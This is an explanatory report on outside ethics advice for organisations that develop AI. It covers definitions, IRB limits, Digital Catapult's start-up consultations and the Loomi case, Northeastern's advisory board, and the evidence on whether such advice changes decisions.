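# Outside ethics advice for organisations that develop AI

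## What counts as outside ethics advice

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) make ethical choices throughout the work, such as whose data to train on, which uses to refuse, and how a system should treat the people who come to rely on it. Some of them ask outsiders for advice on those choices. The outsider can be one philosopher paid by the day, a panel of professors, a nonprofit institute or a permanent board with its own staff. The practice has older roots in medical research. In its guide for EU-funded research projects, *Ethics Advisors and Ethics Advisory Boards* (2023), the European Commission observed that qualified advisers are usually easy to find in medicine and animal welfare but can be harder to find in AI.

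People who build AI often need help with ethics. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners at technology companies. Practitioners had become more aware of ethical problems, and work on those problems had become more professional, but practitioners often still lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well. They had begun to consult outsiders such as users and subject experts, though there was often friction.

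### The definition and the parties

An outside ethics adviser is a person or body outside the developer's staff that gives judgements or recommendations on the ethics of the developer's work. A developer is any organisation that builds AI systems, from a three-person start-up to a large laboratory. The definition applies regardless of how good the adviser is, whether anyone heeds the advice, and who pays for it.

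The European Commission uses a stricter definition. Its "ethics advisor" is an individual expert, and its "ethics advisory board" is a group of three or more. When the Commission's own review requires the appointment, the advisers must come from outside the project and the department that runs it, and must have no economic, professional or family tie that could compromise their advice. A senior colleague who gives similar guidance is called an "ethics mentor". This definition suits a funder, which has to decide whose judgement to accept. Applied to the AI industry, it would exclude every adviser who depends on a developer's fee, and those are among the cases most worth examining. It is more useful to include them and assess how independent they are.

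The developer, the adviser, whoever pays, and the people the product affects all have a stake in any such arrangement. The developer often pays. When a funder pays or sets the terms, the adviser addresses the funder as well as the developer. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic science, may ask a project to appoint an adviser. The ERC's *Ethics guidance* gives the adviser's purposes as helping the researchers and giving the council some assurance about them. These purposes can conflict, since a researcher may speak less freely to someone who also reports to the funder.

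The people affected by an AI system rarely sit on the bodies that advise its developer. The developer should interview them, but an interview with a user provides evidence about what that user wants or fears. That evidence becomes advice only when someone has the task of using it to judge the project.

Five people run a hypothetical company that makes a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. They rent the underlying language model from a larger firm and have no ethicist or lawyer. They have to decide whether the bot may tell a user that it missed her, whether it should try to prolong a conversation when she says goodnight, what it should do when she mentions suicide, and whether to admit fifteen-year-olds.

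### Audit, testing, compliance and internal review

Several other kinds of scrutiny cover the same products, and companies sometimes present one as another. They differ in the question they are meant to answer, what they produce, and who can use the result.

| Activity | Question | Product | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ethics advice | Should the developer do this, and on what terms? | A reasoned judgement or recommendation | The developer, or a funder that has made review a condition |
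| Audit | Does the system or organisation meet stated criteria? | A finding, with the evidence for it | Directors, investors, insurers, customers, regulators |
| Technical safety testing | What can the system do, and how does it fail? | Measurements and reports of failures | Engineers and whoever decides on release |
| Legal compliance work | What does the law require, and has the developer done it? | Legal opinions, records, filings | Managers, then regulators and courts |
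| Review by the developer's own staff | Any of these questions | An internal recommendation or decision | Managers, who also control the reviewers' jobs |

Auditing is the activity most similar to outside ethics advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that outside experts audit the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. The auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper's list of risks includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, the obvious worries about a companion chatbot, so an auditor and an ethics adviser may cover the same subjects. The auditor checks whether the five-person company follows its written policy on users who mention suicide, and whether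 that policy matches good practice in the industry. The adviser can say that the policy is wrong, or that the company should not cultivate attachment in lonely people at all. The two roles still overlap somewhat, because applying "good practice" takes judgement and the proposed audit reports would also contain recommendations.

Assessors of AI companies already distinguish between consulting outside experts and being audited externally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' plans for managing severe risks, gave one company 10% on the criterion of external auditors. The company had promised to involve outside experts "where appropriate" but had not mentioned auditors.

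Technical testing can establish how a system behaves, but not whether that behaviour is acceptable. If testers find that the chatbot encourages a distressed user in two conversations out of a thousand, the company still has to decide whether two is too many. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, counted setting such thresholds among the hardest parts of assessing AI risk, along with deciding how fair a system needs to be. They suggested that an ethics board could itself commission an audit or a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its faults. The board would still have to make its own judgement about the results. They also warned that other teams might check less carefully because they assumed the board had done it.

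Ethics advice can be hard to distinguish from legal compliance because "ethics" in EU research funding covers legal questions as well as moral ones. An adviser may well explain which approvals a project needs, but the European Commission states that advisers whose appointment it has required may not be held responsible for the project's compliance. The Commission enforces compliance through separate instruments, up to an ethics audit after a substantial breach, which can leave the project with a smaller grant or none. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) also separates advice from enforcement, listing mentors, advisers and boards under one heading and checks, reviews and audits under another.

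A developer's own staff can ask every question that an outsider asks, often with better knowledge of the product. A body's name does not show whether it is internal or external. Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", and their examples include both Microsoft's internal committee and the Oversight Board that Meta set up for Facebook and Instagram. Some companies have both kinds. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for AI governance, cites the software maker SAP, whose external advisory board on AI ethics works together with an internal committee. The framework also describes panels that combine academics and ethicists with a company's own engineers and lawyers. Only some members of a mixed panel are outside advisers, and it matters a good deal who sets the agenda.

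### Three forms and three properties

Outside ethics advice comes in three basic forms. In a consultation, a developer asks advisers to discuss its project and remains free to ignore their advice. Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, has held such consultations with start-ups. In conditional review, a project must complete an ethics review before it receives money, computing power or permission. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a programme of this kind at Stanford University. A standing board has fixed members and a continuing remit at one or more developers. Google and Meta have each set one up.

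Real arrangements mix these. The European Commission reviews the ethics of a proposal before it signs the grant, and that review can oblige the project to appoint an adviser for its full duration. The funding condition then creates something close to a small standing board. A modest project with few issues gets one adviser, while a project gets a board if the grant is large or the issues call for several kinds of expertise.

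The form of the advice is by itself a poor guide to its worth, which has to be judged by three properties. The first is independence, the adviser's freedom to reach and state conclusions that the developer dislikes without losing post, pay or access. Under the Commission's rules, an adviser may not reveal anything about a project without written approval from the project or the funding body, so she can ask the funder if the project objects. An adviser who signs a similar clause with a private company has no such alternative. She is free to reach a conclusion the company dislikes, but she cannot disclose it without the company's approval.

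An adviser's authority is determined by what follows once the advice is given. At the lowest level, the developer doesn't have to reply. At the highest, the developer has bound itself by contract or statute to follow the adviser's decisions, as Meta has with its board's decisions about individual posts. Many arrangements fall in between. An EU adviser, for example, cannot halt a project but may urge the Commission, without restriction, to open a check or a review of it, and researchers who know this will probably take the adviser seriously.

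Access covers what the adviser gets to see, and when. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far the auditor has to rely on the company's own account, and the same test works for advice. An adviser can learn what the chatbot company's product does by reading a sample of real conversations, with the users' consent, whereas the company's slides show only what the founders believe about it. Timing matters as much. The European Commission wants consultation built into a project's key decisions, rather than a request for approval afterwards.

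### Four doubtful cases

The five-person company now has four outsiders in its life, and it would like to call all of them ethics advisers.

Suppose a chatbot company pays a consultant to write its ethics policy. She counts as an outside adviser if she uses her own judgement about what the policy should contain. If the founder has already decided that the bot may say "I missed you" and wants only the wording, she does not count, because she is only drafting. Her fee does not disqualify her under the definition used here, although it would raise a conflict of interest under the Commission's rules. It does make her less independent, since the company can decline to hire her again. If the company asks her a year later whether the policy is working, she will also have the problem of assessing her own work.

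A laboratory that tests the underlying model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, does not count as an outside ethics adviser, because this is technical testing. Even excellent results may have no bearing on whether a program should simulate love. The laboratory would be giving ethics advice if it also argued in its report, with reasons, that the company should keep the product from minors.

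A grant panel that asks what harm a company's chatbot could do to society, and withholds funding until it gets a satisfactory answer, counts as a source of outside ethics advice even if the company never asked for its opinion. The panel has real authority but limited access, mostly to what the applicants chose to write down. A panel that only checked whether the ethics section of the form had been filled in would not count, because it would not be giving a judgement.

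The last case is a group of trustees who can appoint some of a company's directors. Anthropic, a frontier developer (one that makes the most capable general-purpose models), has such a trust. Its trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors, in numbers meant to grow to a majority of the board. Such trustees may have more influence over a company's conduct than any adviser, but appointing directors does not count as outside ethics advice because it is not a judgement on a specific question, such as whether a chatbot should flirt. A trustee who tells the chief executive that a launch is a mistake is giving outside ethics advice, and the trustee's power over board appointments gives the chief executive a reason to listen.

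### Why research ethics committees do not fill the gap

Universities and hospitals already have committees that might be expected to do this work. These are research ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards (IRBs). They are outside the research team, they have authority, and investigators must show them the study plan. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed men with syphilis and left them untreated. Its purpose was to protect the people on whom scientists experiment, and the federal regulation that followed, the Common Rule, still focuses on protecting them.

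Much AI work never reaches a committee because it doesn't involve human subjects as the regulation defines them. The regulation defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Training a model on public posts or on records without names usually falls outside this definition or qualifies for an exemption. Bernstein and colleagues report that Stanford's IRB considers the study of an algorithm, as opposed to the study of human behaviour, outside its remit.

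Where a review board does have jurisdiction, the regulation limits the risks it may consider. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), concluded that most boards would take this clause to exclude harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. It also found that boards may count benefits to everyone but not harms to everyone, even though AI's most important harms fall on groups. SACHRP was terminated on March 31, 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*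 page.

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP observed that many IRBs routinely consider risks to family members, bystanders and communities as well as to the volunteers in a study, and argued that they should. Such people can be harmed, and after the Tuskegee study the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men. The committee said that which harms a board should consider depends on "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm stems from the research. Its example was a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board should deal with stigma for the families, which would be a direct effect, but not with the possibility that the government would later adopt a policy of closer surveillance for such families, which would be speculative.

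That boundary makes some sense. Committees already face complaints of "mission creep", and a board that could block a study because of what some future government might do with the findings could veto almost any study. But the reasoning fits AI products badly, because a program may go on sale only weeks after it is studied. If a university tested the companion chatbot on forty students, its IRB would ask about consent, privacy and what happens when a participant becomes distressed. The effect that a million such companions might have on how teenagers make friends would count as long-range, so the IRB would not consider it. Some committees have begun reviewing more kinds of projects while keeping the same boundary. The University of Washington, for example, now requires review of certain AI projects that use data without names, citing the risk that someone could re-identify the research subjects.

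The five-person company would probably not come before any ethics committee. The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, and HHS gives privately funded research at private institutions as an example of research it does not cover. Many institutions voluntarily apply the rule to all their research. But a start-up can release its chatbot without review by an ethics committee if it takes no federal research grant, has no university partner and runs no trial under the separate rules for drugs and medical devices.

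## How an ethics consultation for a start-up works

The best documented consultation service for AI start-ups began in Britain in 2018. The innovation agency Digital Catapult ran it for companies in its Machine Intelligence Garage, an accelerator that gave start-ups free computing power and business advice for a limited period. The ethics advice was part of the programme, so it reached founders who might never have looked for an ethicist. Most of the evidence about the service comes from Digital Catapult and members of its ethics committee, who knew the procedure well but had an interest in its success.

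### The committee

Digital Catapult set up the committee in July 2018, according to CSER's *Contributing to Digital Catapult AI Ethics Framework* (2018). CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is a University of Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, chaired the committee. One of its two groups, a steering board, advised on strategy and oversaw the development of tools. The board included a High Court judge and the heads of the Open Data Institute and the Royal Statistical Society.

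The advisory group worked directly with the start-ups. Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) lists its members as Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher who had been a software engineer at Google; Burkhard Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory; Laura James, an entrepreneur in residence at Cambridge's Computer Lab; and Christine Henry, a product manager at Amnesty International. Between them they had written software, run products and worked with young companies, though none held a post in moral philosophy. Two advisers led each consultation, and by April 2020 more than 35 companies had had one, or about 18 per adviser if the four shared them equally. By then demand had outgrown the group, and Digital Catapult was recruiting more advisers.

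As CSER noted, start-ups have little time for abstract discussion, which makes them perhaps the hardest test of any ethical tool. But a new company can build good habits into its product from the start, without having to rework old systems.

### From principles to questions

The committee first wrote an Ethics Framework, which the advisers used in every consultation. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) describes its four levels. The top level consists of five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (people's power to decide for themselves), justice, and explicability (making a system understandable and someone answerable for it). The second level restates the principles as seven working concepts. The third turns the concepts into questions, and the fourth points to practical tools, such as software libraries that look for bias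 in data.

The questions below are shortened from Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework*.

| Principle | Working concept | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Be clear about the benefits | How likely are the benefits, and how will you show them? |
| Beneficence | Consider the business model | What happens to data and software if someone buys the company? |
| Non-maleficence | Know and manage the risks | Which customers or uses would you refuse, and how do you decide? |
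| Non-maleficence | Use data responsibly | Can people remove themselves from the dataset, and from models trained on it? |
| Autonomy | Be open and understandable in communications | Do you tell people about possible risks clearly and directly? |
| Justice | Promote diversity, equality and inclusion | Could the product harm the rights of particular groups? |
| Explicability | Be worthy of trust | Who is accountable if things go wrong, and are they the right people? |

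The founders of the five-person company with the companion chatbot would get almost no guidance from "avoid harm". Asking them which groups are at risk from foreseeable uses might get them talking about lonely fifteen-year-olds. The tools at the bottom level, such as bias detectors, would help less.

Digital Catapult chose questions over rules because questions don't assume one correct answer. The framework does impose some value judgements, although Digital Catapult maintained that it doesn't. In the text on diversity, Digital Catapult says it will favour companies that value and seek diversity, and in the text on benefits, it says that benefits should outweigh risks. These are reasonable values for a public-spirited accelerator to hold.

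The consultations also did less than the theory behind the questions requires. Morley and colleagues trace the third level to the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which seeks to establish norms through open discussion. They argue that when a company develops its ethical code, the people its system may affect must take part and be able to change the design. But a consultation included only the founders and two advisers. Users did not take part, and the advisers knew about them only from the company or from general experience.

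### The opening consultation, the workshop and the deep dive

Every start-up in the accelerator had an opening consultation as part of its induction. The founders already knew the framework, so they knew roughly what to expect. The two advisers went through the product with them, and the conversation typically ended with practical steps for the company. Digital Catapult told the founders that the advisers were not there to judge them and would not remove anyone from the programme. It had considered having the group rule on each application but decided against it, reasoning that people speak more openly when they are not about to be passed or failed. People disagree about whether advisers should have more power than this.

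The one-day workshop was mainly for founders to learn from each other. They worked through real cases together and compared them with what their own companies did. Digital Catapult reported that people often asked for individual sessions with the committee afterwards.

Selected companies went on to a "deep dive" of about a year. Over several half-day workshops in the first three months, the advisers and the company agreed on a roadmap, a schedule of ethical improvements with milestones. They then met quarterly while the company put the recommendations into practice, and the last months were for conclusions and a written case study. The advisers could also interview and survey employees in different jobs, which gave them much better access than an opening consultation, where they depended largely on what the founders told them.

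The deep dive was also slow and took up much of the advisers' time. By April 2020, more than 35 companies had been through the opening consultation, but only two had finished a deep dive and six more were partway through one.

### What came up with more than 35 companies

After each consultation, Digital Catapult recorded what had come up, removed the names and grouped the results by theme. It published the themes without counts, so they are a better guide to the range of problems than to how common each one was.

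Founders regularly mistook data-protection compliance for ethics. When the advisers asked about responsible use of data, companies replied that they held no personal data, or that they complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that also applied in Britain. The companies considered this a complete answer, so the advisers had to keep returning to the subject. A company can comply with GDPR and still train its system on data that represents some people badly. Even if the chatbot company had its users' valid consent to analyse their conversations, it would still have to decide whether to use the results to keep users talking past midnight.

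Many founders worried that their technology would be used outside the field they had built it for, including by violent groups. Several objected to working with particular industries at all. The advisers recommended that they publish their values, for instance on the company's website, and make their refusal to work with those industries part of company policy. This is a sensible first step but a weak one, because a statement on a website does not bind customers. Founders found it especially hard to control use when they sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the technology into their own products.

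The advisers also asked what would happen to a company's data, services and tools if a buyer with entirely different values took it over. Founders can easily miss this question because they tend to assume that their own good intentions will always guide the business. A start-up that expects to be sold has reason to decide early what data it will collect and when it will delete it.

The discussion of workplace surveillance was more difficult. When a manager at one manufacturing site added employees to an application, the software notified them and asked for their consent. Digital Catapult pointed out that some workers would not feel able to refuse, or would expect to suffer for refusing.

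In another case, an app store had approved a start-up's product for teenagers, so the company made sure the product did not promote drinking, smoking, gambling or sexualised images. The advisers considered this a first step, then discussed whether it is legitimate to promote any products to teenagers, even ones that seem harmless.

In consultations, founders often used "fairness" to mean an absence of bias in the data, but fairness has at least 21 mathematical definitions, which give different results. Companies with fewer than five people found it hard to recruit from varied educational backgrounds because advertising at universities brought in very similar candidates. Other companies wanted terms and conditions in plain English, but found that improving on the industry's usual wording would take a strong legal team.

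Founders had thought of many of these problems before they met an adviser, and some had already turned down projects they considered unfair. The advisers seem to have helped most when they did not accept a first answer, as with GDPR and the consent screen. Digital Catapult found something worth discussing in every case, even when the application had raised no obvious concern.

The companies liked the service but, understandably for a framework with nearly eighty questions, wanted more direction. They asked which issues to deal with first and who in a small team should be responsible for each. They suggested drop-in sessions for problems that arose later. They also kept asking for a checklist, which Digital Catapult declined to provide because it did not want companies to do only the minimum needed for a stamp of approval.

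### Loomi

Digital Catapult published a detailed account of one deep dive. Loomi, a company of about ten people, made a virtual assistant that sorted email, news and other information for its users, and it also sold data services to media and financial firms. According to Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021), the adviser leading the deep dive wrote the roadmap after talks with the team and fitted its five milestones to the company's own plans for the product:

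- **Within a month:** write clear policies on user information before the test version went live, explain terms such as "metadata" to users, and train staff in data protection and in what to do if they came across criminal or disturbing material.
- **Within a quarter:** work out the possible consequences for different groups of people, get useful feedback from test users, and document where each dataset came from and what it was suitable for.
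- **Before a launch or a change of business model:** hold a workshop with outsiders, plan for what would happen to users and their data if the business failed, and find evidence for marketing claims.
- **Every six months:** carry out an ethics review alongside the planned security reviews.
- **Within a year:** consider working with academic researchers on bias and on the product's wider effects.

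Loomi made several changes. It rewrote its description of the product in plain language and added a "why am I seeing this?" button that showed the information behind a recommendation. It limited which employees could see which data, and its system discarded the full text of emails after extracting what it needed. The assistant showed a range of opinions by default, so users who wanted only one side had to change the settings.

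The advice also led the team to examine its training data more closely. Loomi had trained its prototype on the emails of about 150 people at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The team had expected some bias, and it found that the emails were full of corporate and financial jargon, while Loomi's users would also write informally about their private lives. This was both an ethical and an engineering problem, and the remedy was more varied data.

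Digital Catapult acknowledged that Loomi might still be exploring some of the roadmap's milestones when the account appeared. It explained that it offers recommendations because start-up teams often work well beyond their capacity.

The account also makes commercial claims, which are much weaker. After the change in communication, Loomi "experienced an increased 45% conversion rate" of website visitors into customers. This could mean that 45 of every 100 visitors became customers, or that the rate rose by 45%, for example from 2 visitors in 100 to 2.9. The account gives no starting rate, number of visitors or period that would show which is meant. It also reports that the accuracy of Loomi's model rose from 60–70% to 98%, without describing the test.

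Even with clear figures, this case could not show that the ethics advice caused the growth. Digital Catapult conceded that the growth was difficult to attribute to better communication alone, but cited the team's view that many other things had stayed constant. That is hard to accept, because by Digital Catapult's own account Loomi also improved its accuracy, added features and moved towards larger business clients during the deep dive. Start-ups also often gain customers quickly around a launch. There was no comparison with a similar company that had no adviser, and Loomi had joined believing that responsible AI would help its product succeed, so it may already have been unusually well run. Because Loomi sells software for sorting information, it would want that software to be accurate whether or not an ethicist recommended it.

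The account is also not independent, because Digital Catapult provided the service, wrote up the result, and ended the write-up by inviting other start-ups to apply. Loomi's founder, Al Ramich, gave the deep dive ten out of ten, but his rating is good evidence only that he was satisfied. Loomi's roadmap included backing up its marketing claims with evidence, and the 45% figure would not have met that standard.

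Digital Catapult could have designed a fairer test. Because it admitted start-ups in groups, it could have started deep dives at once for half of the companies that wanted one, and a year later for the rest. During that year it could have compared the two halves on measures chosen in advance. With so few companies, the result would still have been rough. The Loomi case is more useful as a record of how advice gets into a product, because it shows how a recommendation about plain language led to a button on the screen.

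### The theory of ethics as a service

Morley and colleagues argue that giving start-ups the framework and the software tools without advisers, though much cheaper, does not work, because nearly all such tools are either too flexible or too strict. If a tool is too flexible, a company can use it to justify what it already wanted to do, for example by picking the definition of fairness that its system happens to satisfy. This invites ethics washing, the use of apparent ethical scrutiny to gain credit without changing conduct. If a tool is too strict, it imposes one interpretation of a principle even though society has not agreed on one and a hospital and a school may need different answers.

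The paper also found that many tools can detect a problem, such as a biased dataset, but offer little help in fixing it. Developers also tend to run a tool once, for compliance, and then forget about it. The paper recommends reviewing a system at three stages: when deciding whether it is the right thing to build, while building it, and after people start using it.

"Ethics as a Service" proposes dividing the work of ethics between a company and an outside board. The name comes from cloud computing, in which a customer can rent bare machines and do everything else itself, rent finished software and control very little, or rent a platform on which to build its own programs. The proposal follows the platform model, with the board supplying the shared foundation and the company doing the work that depends on knowing its product.

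| Task | Company alone (too flexible) | Ethics as a service | Outside body alone (too strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Company | Outside board | Outside body |
| Decide what each principle means for the product | Company | Company | Outside body |
| Choose the tools | Company | Company, from the board's approved list | Outside body |
| Review the product at three stages | Company | Company | Outside body |
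| Audit systems and conduct | Company | Outside board | Outside body |

If everything is left to outsiders, employees may lose the skill and the sense of responsibility to make ethical decisions themselves, while leaving everything to the company creates a conflict of interest. The division in the middle column addresses both problems in principle. But it gives the board two jobs that may conflict, because founders who know that the board will later audit them have a reason to be guarded when they ask it for advice. Digital Catapult had kept its own advisers purely advisory for a similar reason.

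The British service tested only part of the theory. Morley and colleagues call it a partial pilot, made up of the framework, the consultations and the board, and acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the full arrangement works in practice. They were also not independent of the service. The paper discloses that Floridi chaired the board, three other authors had been working for Digital Catapult, and Digital Catapult partly funded Morley's work on applied AI ethics.

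### An on-request board at Northeastern University

Northeastern University in Boston organised its service differently. In July 2022, its Institute for Experiential AI launched an advisory board of 44 experts from universities and companies, including people from the Mayo Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Honeywell. Cansu Canca, an ethicist, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, chaired the board. The full board meets only twice a year, according to TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges*, and small teams work on individual cases.

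An organisation sends in a request, and the board forms a subcommittee of members with relevant expertise. According to Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*, the subcommittee considers the question from all relevant perspectives and then resolves the case. Kelly adds in *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* that clients pay a consulting fee for the experts' time, and that the chairs may decline a request because of a conflict of interest or an ethical concern.

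The main advantage of this arrangement is that each company can get advisers suited to its product. A company with a diagnostic tool can get a hospital's compliance manager, and one with a shopping app can get a specialist in user interfaces. Digital Catapult's small advisory group, by contrast, had to deal with everything from materials engineering to retail.

The disadvantage is that a client must recognise that it has an ethical question and be willing to pay for an answer. Digital Catapult's advisers found something to discuss even with companies whose applications looked unproblematic, and such companies would have had little reason to consult the Boston board. Nigel Duffy, a former head of AI at the accounting firm EY, also told TechTarget that many companies would rather keep sensitive subjects such as bias in-house. He considered the board essentially academic and thought it could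 be most useful as a link to the communities that AI affects.

Northeastern's clients can ignore the advice, as Digital Catapult's start-ups could. Canca said at the launch that the board was "not a review board or a compliance board". But Baeza-Yates told TechTarget that the board might publicise its recommendations if a technology was risky. This could protect the public, but it would also give a company with something to hide another reason not to consult the board.

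### What has become of the two services

Digital Catapult has abandoned the consultation model. It gave its reasons in *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, a case study on the British government's website. Without extended support, the consultations had created only limited change. Advisers spent most of the time learning about the start-up's background, and companies left without guidance on how to tackle the problems they had discussed. In the 2020 report, by contrast, consultations typically ended with concrete steps. The case study deserves more weight because Digital Catapult had no obvious reason to understate its own results.

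The replacement was a training programme. Each workshop covered one area of ethics and gave founders a tool for it, which they discussed with each other in separate mentoring sessions. They began with an "ethics MOT", named after Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars, which helped them choose priorities and draw up a roadmap. A questionnaire on data ethics produced a label showing how the company was doing. The questionnaire and label were similar to the checklist and stamp that Digital Catapult had earlier refused to supply. The programme also has the weakness that Morley and colleagues found in flexible tools, because founders largely assess themselves. Digital Catapult acknowledged that success depends on how seriously founders take it.

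The accelerator has ended too. Digital Catapult reported that the last of its 17 groups finished in 2023, after more than 150 start-ups had taken part. Its successor is part of BridgeAI, a national programme that helps industries such as construction and agriculture adopt AI. Digital Catapult says the new accelerator includes responsible AI practices from the first day, but mentions the independent ethics committee only in connection with the old one.

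Consultations have not disappeared altogether. In 2026, Digital Catapult advertised for a *Senior Responsible Innovation Manager* to provide consultations, risk assessments and training to outside organisations, including start-ups, at a salary of about £60,000 to £70,000. The manager would also advise Digital Catapult's leadership, monitor compliance and work with academic researchers. Under this arrangement, a start-up would still get outside advice, but from Digital Catapult's staff instead of two members of an independent committee.

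Northeastern still offers its board. The flyer *Responsible AI Practice* (2025) lists it alongside other services, including audits of AI models and help with governance. Canca was directing that wider practice in February 2026, when it hosted the event *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). The board's availability does not show how often companies use it.

The newest British scheme for small firms goes much further towards certification. In December 2026, Manchester Metropolitan University announced a Responsible AI Charter for small and medium-sized businesses, as part of a £12.8 million programme to promote AI in Greater Manchester. The university's *New ChallengeAI charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) describes a funded three-day course covering subjects such as data protection, intellectual property and bias. Businesses that meet the standard may display a charter mark and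 are then audited every year, and participants can train as auditors themselves. The annual audit provides the follow-up that Digital Catapult's consultations lacked. But the charter is mainly for businesses that adopt AI, and a three-day course on safeguards leaves little room to discuss the chatbot company's question, whether its product should encourage people to grow attached to it.

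## What developers without ethics staff gain, and what it costs

The usual argument for outside help is that small developers make choices with ethical consequences but lack the people and time to examine them. Proponents say that outsiders can supply what is missing, that their advice changes what developers do, and that the benefit exceeds the cost. The argument fails if any of these claims is false. There is fairly good evidence that small developers need help, but much weaker evidence that advice changes their decisions or that the change is worth the money.

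### Whether small developers need help

A company with five employees can have a million users. The founders of the companion chatbot company rent their language model from a larger firm, which has already made some of the most important choices, such as what the model refuses to discuss. But the founders still have to choose the bot's personality and age limit themselves. The need for outside advice is less obvious for a start-up whose software predicts how an alloy will wear. Digital Catapult found something to discuss with every company it advised, but people whose job is to look for ethical questions usually find one, and it may not be worth an afternoon of a founder's time.

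The most direct evidence of what developers lack is now old. In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) collected 54 survey responses from people who work on AI products and held six interviews. Ethical design was very important to 91% of respondents, though many seemed to take it to mean protecting data. When they named the principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% chose privacy and security and only 7% chose autonomy and solidarity. Just 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. The gap was smaller for codes of conduct, which about 20% had used and about 24% said they would find useful. So there was some unmet demand, but it was not strong.

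Respondents also disagreed about who should be responsible for ethical design. Only 13% thought a company's executives should hold any of the responsibility, while 24% thought everyone involved should. These figures are opinions, and the share of companies that had put an executive in charge could be higher or lower. One interviewee said that people wanted to do the right thing, but "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

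The sample was small (13% of 54 is seven people) and largely self-selected. The researchers shared the survey link through social media and mailing lists, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. Only 15 respondents said they worked at start-ups. The start-up interviewees came from Digital Catapult's accelerator, and three of the paper's six authors were affiliated with Digital Catapult.

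In one of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But more than 120 of the 161 studies in the review found that even people with responsible-AI duties often lacked the expertise for them. Generative AI has made this worse, because practitioners struggle to say what a fair answer would be when a model can produce almost any text. They also find it hard to design around a general-purpose model that somebody else trained, as the chatbot company has to.

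There seems to be no 2025 or 2026 survey of small AI companies to compare with the older one. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, gives some indirect evidence. Bias testing, audits and adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its faults) need specialist teams, training and tools, so they usually require approval from senior managers. A start-up's founder can approve this work quickly, but the company still lacks the team, training and tools to do it.

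Crockett, Brophy and colleagues, who worked with small businesses in Manchester, described a similar shortage. The businesses had some toolkits for ethical design available but generally lacked the skills, knowledge and resources to apply them. Training schemes are one response. *The GM AI Foundry* (Lawton, Boswell and Crockett, 2023) presented the Manchester programme as a model for training small firms in responsible AI. Dublin Chamber's *EAI Corp* (2025) announced a European project to train managers and young technical staff at small firms in the ethical use of AI. Such courses can give a founder general knowledge, but she still has nobody to question her about her own product.

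### What an outsider can add

Outsiders bring technical knowledge, among other things. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. A founder who did this would believe she had been thorough. A statistician could explain in an hour that the measures conflict, and that she has to choose one and defend the choice.

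Experts from the product's field also have different loyalties from the company's staff. The review describes healthcare projects in which clinicians and other medical experts worked with AI companies and objected that speed to market and profit conflicted with standards of patient care. An engineer with shares in the company might have had the same worry but would also have had a financial reason not to raise it.

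However, an adviser cannot stand in for the people who use the product. A 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which the review also covers, found that AI practitioners and the general public rank values differently, with the public more likely to put safety and privacy first. An ethicist can warn the founders about this difference, but she is not a typical member of the public.

In 2026 a founder can get a competent list of ethical questions from a general-purpose chatbot for almost nothing, so it makes little sense to pay a person for one. A human adviser is worth paying mainly for persistence, for experience of how similar products went wrong, and because the founders will have to face the adviser again in three months.

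Founders still have to spend their own time on outside advice. If all five attend a half-day consultation, the company loses two and a half working days before anyone has acted on a recommendation. Many recommendations also have to be made specific enough for engineers to use. Deng and colleagues found that people with backgrounds in ethics, law and design often struggled to do this with principles, and an outsider who has never seen the company's code will probably find it harder still.

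### Whether advice changes decisions

In individual cases, advice changed a product. Loomi, for example, added a button to explain its recommendations. But Digital Catapult itself later concluded that consultations without extended support had changed little.

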